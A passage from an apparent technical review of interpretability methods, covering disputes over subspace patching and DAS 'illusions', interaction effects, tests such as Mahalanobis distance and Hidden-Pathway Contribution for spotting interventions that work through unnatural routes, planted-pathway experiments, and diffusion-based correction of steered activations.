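#### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An intervention can also have an effect that stays hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number k that stands for the context. The class with the highest score wins:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + ½ · unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + k − 1

For B₁ + δ, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B tie at 0.25, and the network breaks ties in favour of A. C scores k − 0.5 and wins once k exceeds 0.75. On natural states, unit 3 is 0, so C scores k − 1 and can't win until k exceeds 1.25. If a researcher tests the intervention only at k = 0, it appears to work correctly. At k = 1, it produces class C, which no natural state would produce in that context. Researchers can reduce the risk of missing such errors by testing more contexts, but they can't test all of them.

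### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued about hidden pathways in an earlier dispute over DAS. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a learned direction can control a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

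h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first hidden number, h₁, is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, is *dormant*, because it would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Patching h₁ alone doesn't change the output, and neither does patching h₂ alone, since h₂ is zero in both runs.

Patching along the direction halfway between the two, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has the full effect. Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activations (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) differ by 4/√2 along this direction, and moving the second that far along it gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected number and adds half of it to the dormant number, which affects the output.

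#### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The model needs information about which of the two names came first. The researchers trained DAS to find a direction for this order in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to play little part in the task. These activations have 3,072 entries, but the MLP's output has 768. The null-space of its output matrix therefore takes up at least three quarters of the dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions.

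They also trained a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the patch.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
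| MLP: same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part makes little difference. Every direction there can affect some later component, so the researchers removed the part that doesn't affect the queries of three name-mover heads. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

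They expect the problem to be common. Suppose one component writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one reads it. Any MLP in between receives the feature as input, so some direction in its hidden activations will vary with the feature. Some other direction can write the feature to the stream, because the MLP's output can point anywhere. DAS can then combine the two directions.

#### The reply

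In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions reflect how a network distributes information.

They argue that the null-space test can reject even a good direction. In the three-number network, h₃ carries the signal, but part of its direction (0, 0, 1) lies in the null-space, namely (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they patch with only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The remaining part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the correct direction appears to fail the test.

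This result depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length makes the output 5 again. But the test still can't distinguish the two candidate directions here, because the illusory one passes too. The network has a single output number, so only one direction lies outside the null-space, and both candidates reduce to it. The example is too small to show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers.

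Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right. They add that the percentage of preference removed can mislead, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing anything that matters. But GPT-2 usually has a much larger preference, with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7% of the logit difference reduces those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with an effect of this size could together reverse the answer.

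In a second set of experiments, Makelov and colleagues changed the facts GPT-2 XL recalled, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only reproduce the one answer it was trained on, and that a fair test needs many training examples and separate test examples. This objection doesn't apply to the IOI directions, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

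#### What each side concedes

Wu and colleagues agree that the effect will be common in MLPs. In their own experiments on IOI, they obtained nearly the same accuracies, about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. Makelov and colleagues accept that DAS can find directions the model does use, and they recommend applying it to the residual stream and checking the results with other methods.

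Makelov and colleagues also admit that their three-number example depends partly on how the hidden layer is described. If we rotate the layer's axes, the illusory direction takes the place of h₃ and looks like the one that carries the signal. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the numbers inside an MLP with those in the residual stream. They think that components are meaningful units and that mixing them makes explanations worse, but they have no definition of the true explanation to appeal to. They also can't rule out that the MLP contains two signals about name order that cancel each other. They consider this unlikely, because it would have to be true of almost every MLP between two communicating components.

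Part of the disagreement is about which states count as natural. Wu and colleagues say that patching stays, by construction, among the activations that inputs produce. The values it copies do come from inputs, but the states it creates may not. Every natural activation in the small network has the form (x, 0, x), which the patched state (3, 2, 1) doesn't fit. Patching h₃ alone also creates an impossible state, (1, 0, 5), but this is harmless because h₁ has no effect on the output. Since both patches create states that no input produces, divergence from natural activations can't by itself settle which direction the network uses.

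### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2, patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. If the output changes roughly in proportion to the activation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

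The network with y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄ shows this. Patching the whole activation changes y by −2: h₁ contributes +2, h₂ contributes −2, and h₃ and h₄ together contribute −2. A method that searches for the largest effect will leave out h₁ and change y by −4, twice as much as patching the whole activation, because h₁ no longer cancels h₂.

DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the intervention's effect grows. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it on the last activation before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a task about whether a film review is positive. Intervening on the learned direction changed the model's preference 3.0 times as much as switching the entire input did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. At most of the places they tested inside the networks, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, including at places where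 the whole patch had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that DAS was trained to match the effect of the whole patch.

In GPT-2's MLP, intervening on the learned direction has an effect of 46.7%, while intervening on the whole MLP has an effect of −8%. If effects add up, everything outside that direction must contribute about −55 percentage points. The residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, at 140.7% against 123.6%, although Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses that direction. An excess therefore doesn't prove that a direction is an illusion, but a larger effect isn't evidence of a better direction either.

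### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. A more flexible map than a rotation could capture any information that does not lie along straight directions. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, we can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

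The proof assumes that different inputs give different activations at every layer, which is almost surely true of transformers in exact arithmetic. It also assumes that, at each layer, every possible output has some activation that produces it, that there are countably many inputs, that the network can hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Under these conditions, an activation identifies its input, so the map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and select an activation that produces the right output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

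The experiments go further than the theorem, because patches succeed even on networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia models solve IOI by first determining the order of the names. With a flexible map, patches gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable map. In a simpler task, all the maps they tried stayed at around 50% for one of the three algorithms.

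Rotations did not have this problem on IOI, where they came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map is therefore sensible, but it assumes something about how the network stores information that the experiment alone can't confirm. The random MLP weights in GPT-2 also show that a single direction can sometimes be flexible enough to mislead.

### Interactions with the rest of the network

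Even if a patched value is natural, its effect can depend on activations elsewhere in the network. Suppose a later layer multiplies two numbers, M and B. Both are 3 on the original prompt and 1 on an altered one, so the outputs are 9 and 1. Lowering M to 1 on the original prompt reduces the output by 6, while raising M to 3 on the altered prompt increases it by only 2. Both experiments measure "the effect of M", and both combine values of M and B that don't occur together on either prompt.

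Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two results, here 4, an interaction effect. For a smooth network they prove that

|interaction| ≤ ‖change in M‖ · ‖change in B‖ · maximum curvature

where B stands for everything that reaches later layers without passing through the patched component. The curvature measures how far the later computation is from linear. In the example, the changes are 2 and 2 and the curvature is 1, which gives exactly 4. The interaction vanishes if the later layers are linear over the relevant range, and the bound shrinks as the two prompts become more alike. When the researchers moved six attention heads of GPT-2 small gradually towards their values on an altered IOI prompt, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

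The choice of altered prompt therefore affects which components seem important. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, patching attention heads into the altered run and patching them out of the original run ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For IOI with unrelated names in the altered prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. One name-mover head had the largest effect of all the heads, 2.575, when patched into the altered run, but an effect of only 0.294 when patched out of the original run.

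Neither figure is simply wrong, because some heads matter only when other heads are working, and an experiment that removes the interaction misses them. But interactions make it risky to infer a component's normal role from a run in which much else has changed. Replacing the outputs of all the heads outside the IOI circuit lowers the model's preference for the right name by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs have already been replaced. These heads therefore help with the task in the first setting and hinder it in the second, and only the first resembles an ordinary run.

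### Why the harm depends on the claim

Grant and colleagues argue that no list of harmless divergences can be complete, because whether a divergence is harmless can depend on the claim being made. In their four-input network, the claim "adding δ makes the network choose class A" is true for both class B states in the original setting. The same experiment also seems to support the claim "adding δ makes the network recognize class A as it normally does", but this is false for B₁.

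One well-known fact-editing method makes a small change to a single MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer, such as Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Other researchers had found that these edits work even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact. To explain this, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated the edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL with an intervention along one direction. The intervention lost nearly all of its effect when they removed the direction's null-space part, so an edit can create a new route to the answer. This undermines the claim that the model had stored the old fact in the edited layer, though it doesn't make the edit less useful.

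To show that a model normally uses a direction, researchers also need evidence from ordinary runs about what writes to it and what reads from it. Makelov and colleagues have both kinds of evidence for their residual-stream direction. The S-inhibition heads, whose output keeps later heads from attending to the repeated name, write to it. The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that the name-mover heads' attention is most sensitive to. The MLP direction has no comparable support, because most of its natural variation lies in the part that the output matrix discards.

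It is still uncertain how often interventions go wrong in this way. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models, and DAS readily used them. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, successful interventions almost never relied on units outside their normal range.

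## Tests that detect a misleading intervention

When an intervention succeeds through a hidden pathway, the model gives the same answer as it would by its normal route, so we can't tell from the output which route it used. Most proposed tests measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones, but the best evidence so far is that this distance hardly helps and that a test has to follow what the later layers do.

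### Four tests on the altered activation

Each of these tests compares an altered activation a with a reference set of natural activations x₁, …, xₙ from the same layer. The simplest takes the distance to the nearest neighbour,

D = smallest ‖a − xᵢ‖

A change of a given length can count equally in a direction that later layers ignore and in one they depend on.

Mahalanobis distance also uses the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the reference set:

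D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This amounts to counting standard deviations from the mean along each of d uncorrelated directions and summing their squares, so D² = z₁² + … + z_d². The formula treats natural activations as a single cloud, so a point in the gap between two clusters, or at the centre of the weekday ring, can score as ordinary.

The local PCA residual allows for a curved region. We find the activation's nearest neighbours (often 30), take their mean m, and compute the few directions Q in which they vary most. The residual is the part of a that those directions can't account for:

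D = ‖(I − QQᵀ)(a − m)‖

Moving an activation along Q does not change its residual. For example, if natural activations lie on a straight line between 0 and 10, a point at 1,000 on the same line has a residual of zero.

The last test is whether a lies in the convex hull of the reference set, which means that

a = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1

Grant and colleagues suggest moving altered activations into the hull of the intended class as a safeguard.

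### Why averages pass

An average of activations always lies in their convex hull, but a new natural activation almost never does. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the earlier points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 10⁶¹³ for 4,096.

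The theorem covers only balls, but the activations of an image classifier showed the same pattern. Even with only 30 of the 512 dimensions, 1% of new ImageNet photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. Having data on a thin curve doesn't help, because the result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing the hull is useless when there are fewer reference points than dimensions.

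Averages also do well on the other tests. In the earlier example, each of 100 activations has a shared part of length 6 and an individual part of length 8. The individual parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The first three rows below compare the average of these activations with a new activation built the same way. The last row uses a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian distribution instead.

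| Test | Average | New natural activation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Local PCA residual, 30 neighbours | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Convex hull | Inside | Outside |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | About 64 |

All four tests rate the average as more natural than a new, real activation, because the real activation has individual detail that the reference set doesn't contain, and averaging removes such detail.

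The 64 in the last row is the square root of 4,096. Each squared z averages 1, so D² averages d. This holds for any distribution with that covariance matrix. For a Gaussian, D also varies very little, and nearly all samples have a D between 62 and 66. The mean has the highest probability density, but there is so little volume near it that samples almost never land there.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed a test with two limits. It compares the log-density of an input with the average log-density of natural data and rejects the input if the difference is large in either direction. For a Gaussian with unit variances, this means accepting a when

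½ · |D² − d| ≤ ε

They set ε from held-out data, so that the test accepts a chosen share of natural inputs, such as 99%.

A lower limit of about 62 would reject both the mean and the midpoint of two independent samples, which lies at about 64/√2, or 45. Rejection shows that these states have less detail than usual, but later layers may not need that detail.

Even with two limits, the test misses a lot. Suppose steering moves an activation by five standard deviations along one direction in which it was average. Its Mahalanobis distance rises from 64 to √(64² + 5²), or 64.2, which is well within the natural range. The Gaussian imitations that Finlayson and colleagues built would also pass, although many layers change the imitations' length by an unnatural amount. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the idea is hard to extend beyond simple distributions,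 and that it had not yet worked for judging single samples from general distributions.

### A threshold of 2 in 4,096 dimensions

The dimension is easy to overlook in practice. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an open-source library for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. One of its tools swaps a component's output between a preferred and a rejected answer and checks whether the patched activation is natural. It flags any activation with a Mahalanobis distance above 2, described as "in σ units".

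This threshold would be reasonable in one dimension, where about 95% of a Gaussian lies within two standard deviations of its mean, but the models in the paper have activations with 4,096 entries, and Nadaf's formula, given above, does not divide by the number of dimensions. If the covariance estimate is accurate, a typical natural activation scores 64. The tool would then flag nearly every natural activation but pass the mean, which would score 0 even though the model may never produce it.

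The library then labels a flagged patch harmless if it changes the reward gap between the two answers by less than 10%, and pernicious otherwise. If it flags every patch, the label depends only on the size of the effect, so any patch that changes the gap by 10% or more counts as pernicious. The tool's reliability score, which is the share of components without a pernicious patch, then measures how many components have little effect.

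Dividing D by √d would bring the typical score to 1, but a threshold of 2 would then be far too loose. An activation could move 110 standard deviations along one direction without exceeding it, and the mean would still pass. Setting both limits from held-out natural activations is safer and also allows for errors in Σ. Σ has no inverse unless the reference set contains more activations than dimensions.

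### Planting hidden pathways

Even with better thresholds, researchers would not know whether distance is related to the route an intervention takes. To find out, they need interventions whose route they already know. Liu and Chen obtained these by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The two main tasks test subject–verb agreement and pronoun gender. In the first, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the second, it chooses between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeds if the model switches to the answer for a paired prompt, such as one with a single key or a queen.

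Each planted unit reads the input x to a later MLP at the last token and computes

output = ReLU(u · x − b)

where u is a fixed direction and b is slightly above the highest value of u · x on any prompt in the benchmark. Suppose that highest value is 4 and b is 4.5. The unit then outputs 0 on every prompt, so the model behaves exactly as before. If an intervention pushes u · x to 5.5, the unit outputs 1 and can change the answer.

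Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time. Half of them read directions in which natural activity varies a lot, so an intervention can trigger them by going too far in a natural direction. The other half read directions in which natural activity hardly varies. The researchers compared four families of pathway, which differ in where the units send their output.

| Family | Where the signal goes | What is unnatural in later layers |
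|---|---|---|
| Silent | Straight to the output | New units that are otherwise always off |
| Hijack | Into one existing neuron | That neuron's value |
| Distributed | Into 64 existing neurons | The values of those neurons |
| In-range | Into 128 existing neurons, each held within its natural range | Only the combination of values |

Interventions were run again with the units in the planted pathway switched off, to find out which route they took. Suppose that for one intervention, the "she" logit minus the "he" logit is 4 with those units on and −1 with them off. That intervention is a wrong-route success, because it succeeded only through the planted pathway.

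Altogether they ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway. The interventions included patches of whole activations, differences between centroids added at up to five times their normal strength, and several versions of DAS.

### What distance reveals about successful interventions

A useful test should give wrong-route successes higher scores than genuine ones. The table shows how well three tests do this, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance). The middle columns give the range over the silent, hijack and distributed families. Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) is Liu and Chen's own test, which works on later layers.

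| Model and task | Nearest neighbour | HPC | HPC, in-range family | Local HPC, in-range family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
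| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Neither nearest-neighbour distance nor the local PCA residual scores above 0.62 for any family. Most of their scores are below 0.5, which means wrong-route successes usually lie *closer* to natural activations than genuine ones do. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Reversing the test wouldn't fix it, because in the Pythia models the scores for agreement are close to chance or slightly above it.

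Mahalanobis distance ranges from 0.28 to 0.82, and nothing about a new model or task would tell a researcher which end to expect.

Nearest-neighbour distance carries some information about interventions in general. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions and used distance to look for all those in which the planted units supplied more than half of the preference for the model's answer, it scored between 0.53 and 0.84. Very large changes disturb the network in many ways, and distance reflects this. But it doesn't help with successful interventions, which are the ones researchers use as evidence.

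Distance tests also raise false alarms. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each test's threshold to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. At those thresholds, the three distance tests flagged 93% to 100% of changes that later layers ignore completely.

Grant and colleagues propose a procedure that goes beyond measuring distance. It takes the part of the altered activation that lies outside the local PCA plane, adds that part to a set of natural activations, and checks whether any output changes. Its false-alarm rate was 4% in the synthetic network but ranged from 23% to 87% in the language models, and it did particularly badly on in-range pathways there. Because it tests only the part outside the plane, it can't detect an intervention that moves the activation too far within the plane.

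### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

HPC measures how much of a decision depends on unusual activity in later layers. It requires only the model and some natural prompts.

1. Run the natural prompts and group them by the model's answer. For each neuron in the later MLPs, record the range of its values at the last token for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Carry out the intervention, and note the answer and the logit difference LD between the two possible answers.
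3. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every later neuron to its recorded range for that answer. A value above the range becomes the top of the range, and a value below it becomes the bottom. Each layer receives the clamped output of the layers before it.
4. Measure how much of the preference for the answer has disappeared, as a fraction of the typical preference on natural prompts:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD after clamping)) / median natural |LD|

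If LD is 5 before clamping and 1 after it, and the typical natural preference is 4, then HPC is 1. Clamping removed 4 from LD, as much as the typical natural preference, so that much of the intervention's effect came from activity that doesn't occur when the model gives this answer on its own. If a change has no effect on later layers, clamping makes no difference and HPC is 0, however far the activation has moved.

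In the four-input network of Grant and colleagues, this test catches one misleading altered state and misses the other. The first scored only through a unit that is always 0 in natural states, so clamping removes the entire score. The second reached a natural value through an unnatural combination of inputs. Clamping doesn't change that value, so HPC is 0.

The language models show the same pattern. In all four, HPC scores between 0.82 and 1.00 on the silent, hijack and distributed families. These are the families in which single neurons leave their natural range, which is what HPC measures. The silent family is especially easy because clamping the planted units to 0 is nearly the same as switching them off, and the researchers switched them off to decide which successes were wrong.

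In-range pathways are the harder and more informative test. HPC scores 0.94 on one model-task pair, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the other seven. A local version first moves each layer's activity onto the local PCA plane of its 30 nearest natural neighbours with the same answer, so it can detect some unnatural combinations. It raises the scores to 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen, but is near chance for gender in GPT-2 and Qwen, where no other test is reliable either.

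Measuring how unusual the later activity is, without clamping it, gives scores between 0.57 and 0.94 on the three easier families, lower than HPC's in almost every row. Activity can be unusual without affecting the decision, and clamping tests whether it does.

These figures are averages over configurations, and results from a single configuration are less stable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, with the same code and random seed, HPC fell from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-route successes fell from 246 to 66. The advantage over local PCA held for every seed in the three larger models.

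### How often DAS used the planted pathways

DAS may find a planted pathway before it finds the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. The table gives the share of successes in which the planted units supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer.

| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
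| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

The low figures for agreement in GPT-2 suggest that DAS tends to select the model's own mechanism when the mechanism's signal is strong enough. DAS selected in-range pathways less often, and they accounted for 6% to 38% of successes.

A direction can also trigger a pathway that was absent from the model when the direction was trained. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the unmodified models, planted the pathways afterwards, and applied the learned direction at up to four times its normal strength. On the gender task, the three easier families still dominated 31% to 77% of the successes. An intervention can therefore mislead if it pushes too far along a direction, even one that the model uses.

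They then tried restricted DAS, which cannot use the direction found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which activations vary most. Most of the real signal for gender should lie in these excluded directions. Restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of gender examples in GPT-2, and the planted pathways dominated all of these successes. In the Pythia models, many of its successes on agreement were genuine, probably because information about agreement extends beyond the excluded directions.

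#### A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers

In GPT-2, Liu and Chen tested whether changing the training objective could steer DAS away from the planted route. They added a penalty that grows as later MLPs' activity moves away from the directions it occupies in natural runs with the intended answer.

On the gender task, the planted pathways dominated 98.5% to 100% of successes in these runs without the penalty. The penalty cut this to between 4.5% and 4.7%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. A direction that works through the model's own mechanism therefore existed, but DAS had found an easier one without the penalty.

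The penalty helped restricted DAS much less. With hijack pathways, it lowered the success rate from 66% to 17%, but the planted pathways dominated all the remaining successes. For the other two families, the success rate fell less, and planted pathways still dominated at least 92% of successes. When DAS cannot reach the real mechanism, a penalty can make false successes rarer without making the remaining successes trustworthy. Nobody has yet tested the penalty on a larger model.

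### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen applied HPC to the same four models without planted units and counted the successes with an HPC above 1. They also tested three of the models on the indirect object identification task.

For standard interventions (whole patches, centroid differences and ordinary DAS), the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task. The altered activation's distance from natural ones was only weakly correlated with HPC, with average rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.21.

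Restricted DAS gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded 2,232 times when it had to avoid only the main direction of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found, and HPC never exceeded 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, under the same restriction, HPC exceeded 1 in 49 of 154 successes on agreement (32%). When restricted DAS had to avoid the four main directions, HPC exceeded 1 in 47 of 155 (30%). On gender, the shares were 14% and 12%, from about 70 successes each.

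All of these cases came from interventions on the last token at layer 20, where ordinary DAS produced only 2 such cases in 808. The neurons involved are active in natural runs but were outside their usual range. Liu and Chen treat the cases as candidates because the route cannot be confirmed without planted pathways. Clamping can also cause other layers to compensate, as in self-repair, so HPC is an imperfect measure of what the decision depends on.

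#### What a low rate can rule out

A rate of 0.8% means little unless we know how many wrong-route successes the test would have caught. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. The threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes from the silent, hijack and distributed families, but at most 2.6% from the in-range family.

If natural hidden pathways resemble the first three families, the result is reassuring. The test catches at least 80% of such cases, so an observed rate of 0.8% implies a true rate of at most about 1%. If they resemble the in-range family, we can infer almost nothing from the result, because even if the test catches 2.6% of cases, a true rate of 30% would produce about the same observed rate. There is no evidence that the true rate is that high, but these experiments can't exclude it.

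HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways through attention or other positions. In the two largest models, the researchers checked only every second MLP. The natural ranges came from the same prompt templates as the interventions, and every task was a choice between two answers.

### A checking procedure

The evidence supports a fairly short set of checks for researchers who want to use a successful intervention to explain a model.

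1. State the claim first. If it is only that a vector controls the output, the route doesn't matter and the remaining steps are unnecessary.
2. Measure the distance from natural activations, with lower and upper limits set on held-out data. A result far outside them is a reason to reduce the strength of the intervention, but a result within them is no evidence that the route is right.
3. Compute HPC for the successes, in both the plain and the local version, and compare it with HPC for whole patches at the same place. This is affordable, since Liu and Chen could run 1,500 interventions with all their tests in 2 to 12 minutes on one graphics card.
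4. Plant some pathways in the model under study, including in-range ones, and report what share of wrong-route successes the test catches. Without this figure, readers can't interpret a low rate.
5. If DAS found the direction, train it again with the penalty on later layers and see whether it still succeeds. Don't count success in a restricted subspace as evidence of the model's own mechanism, with or without the penalty.
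6. Repeat the intervention in other contexts, as Grant and colleagues recommend, and look in ordinary runs for components that write to the direction and read from it. That last check is the only one here that doesn't depend on an altered state, so it matters most where HPC is weak.

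## Methods that keep interventions close to natural states

Researchers have also tried to prevent unnatural states instead of detecting them afterwards. Each method changes an activation while holding some property of it fixed, such as its length or its distance from natural examples. Several methods reduce how much steering degrades a model's text, but none controls which computational pathway the later layers use.

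### A learned distribution of activations

The most general approach is to learn what natural activations look like and then correct any activation that deviates. Luo and colleagues do this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. They ran Llama models on a billion tokens of web text, recorded the activations at a middle layer, and rescaled every entry to have mean 0 and variance 1. During training, they mix an activation z₀ with random noise ε:

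z(t) = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε

From z(t) and t, the network learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Moving the opposite way in small steps, from t = 1 to t = 0, turns pure noise into a new activation. To correct a steered activation, the researchers start halfway:

1. Add the steering vector.
2. Mix the result evenly with random noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
3. Remove the noise with the trained network in 20 steps.
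4. Undo the rescaling and let the model finish its run.

More noise gives the network more freedom to correct the activation but erases more of the original.

A Gaussian distribution shows which changes survive. Suppose the directions are independent and natural activations have mean 0 and standard deviation σ along one of them. An ideal network would turn a position x along that direction into

σ / √(σ² + 1) · (x + ε)

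Denoising keeps changes along directions in which natural activations vary a lot and removes most of the change along directions in which they hardly vary. A shift of 4 shrinks only to 3.98 if σ is 10, but to 0.40 if σ is 0.1. Denoising should therefore weaken the half of Liu and Chen's planted pathways that respond to directions with little natural variation, but have little effect on the other half.

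Denoising would also do little to make an average resemble a natural activation. At the overall mean, x is 0, so along a direction with σ = 10 the result stays within about 1 of the mean, while natural activations typically lie about 10 away. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the trained network may behave differently.

#### How good the learned distribution is

Luo and colleagues compared generated activations with real ones using Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets differ in their means and covariances. For Llama 8B, the distance was 5.93 for generated activations, 6.91 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and 2.60 for a second set of real activations. Gaussian imitations would score nearly perfectly on this measure, although Finlayson and colleagues found that many layers process them differently from natural activations.

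The effect on the language model is better evidence. When Luo and colleagues added noise to real activations, denoised them and put them back, the model's loss on new text rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for reconstructions from the sparse autoencoder. Later layers could therefore still use most of what the original activations contained.

#### Effects on steering

They then denoised activations that had been steered with 500 sparse autoencoder features, with vectors for personality traits, or with a difference-of-means vector for positive sentiment. A language model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. In all three settings, denoising allowed stronger expression of the concept at the same fluency. It helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation. The sparse autoencoder results suggest that some features had seemed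 ineffective partly because steering with them disrupted the model.

Steering with a vector for a malicious persona produced equally fluent text at strength 3 with denoising and at strength 2 without it. Fluency was only 34 out of 100 in both cases, so denoising allowed stronger steering, but the text was still poor.

The diffusion model also treats each token position separately and has no access to the activation before steering, so it can produce an activation that is typical of web text in general but doesn't fit the sentence. The result is also almost surely unreachable, because the added noise is continuous and the activation therefore falls in one of the holes that Mishra and colleagues describe.

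### A limit on steering strength

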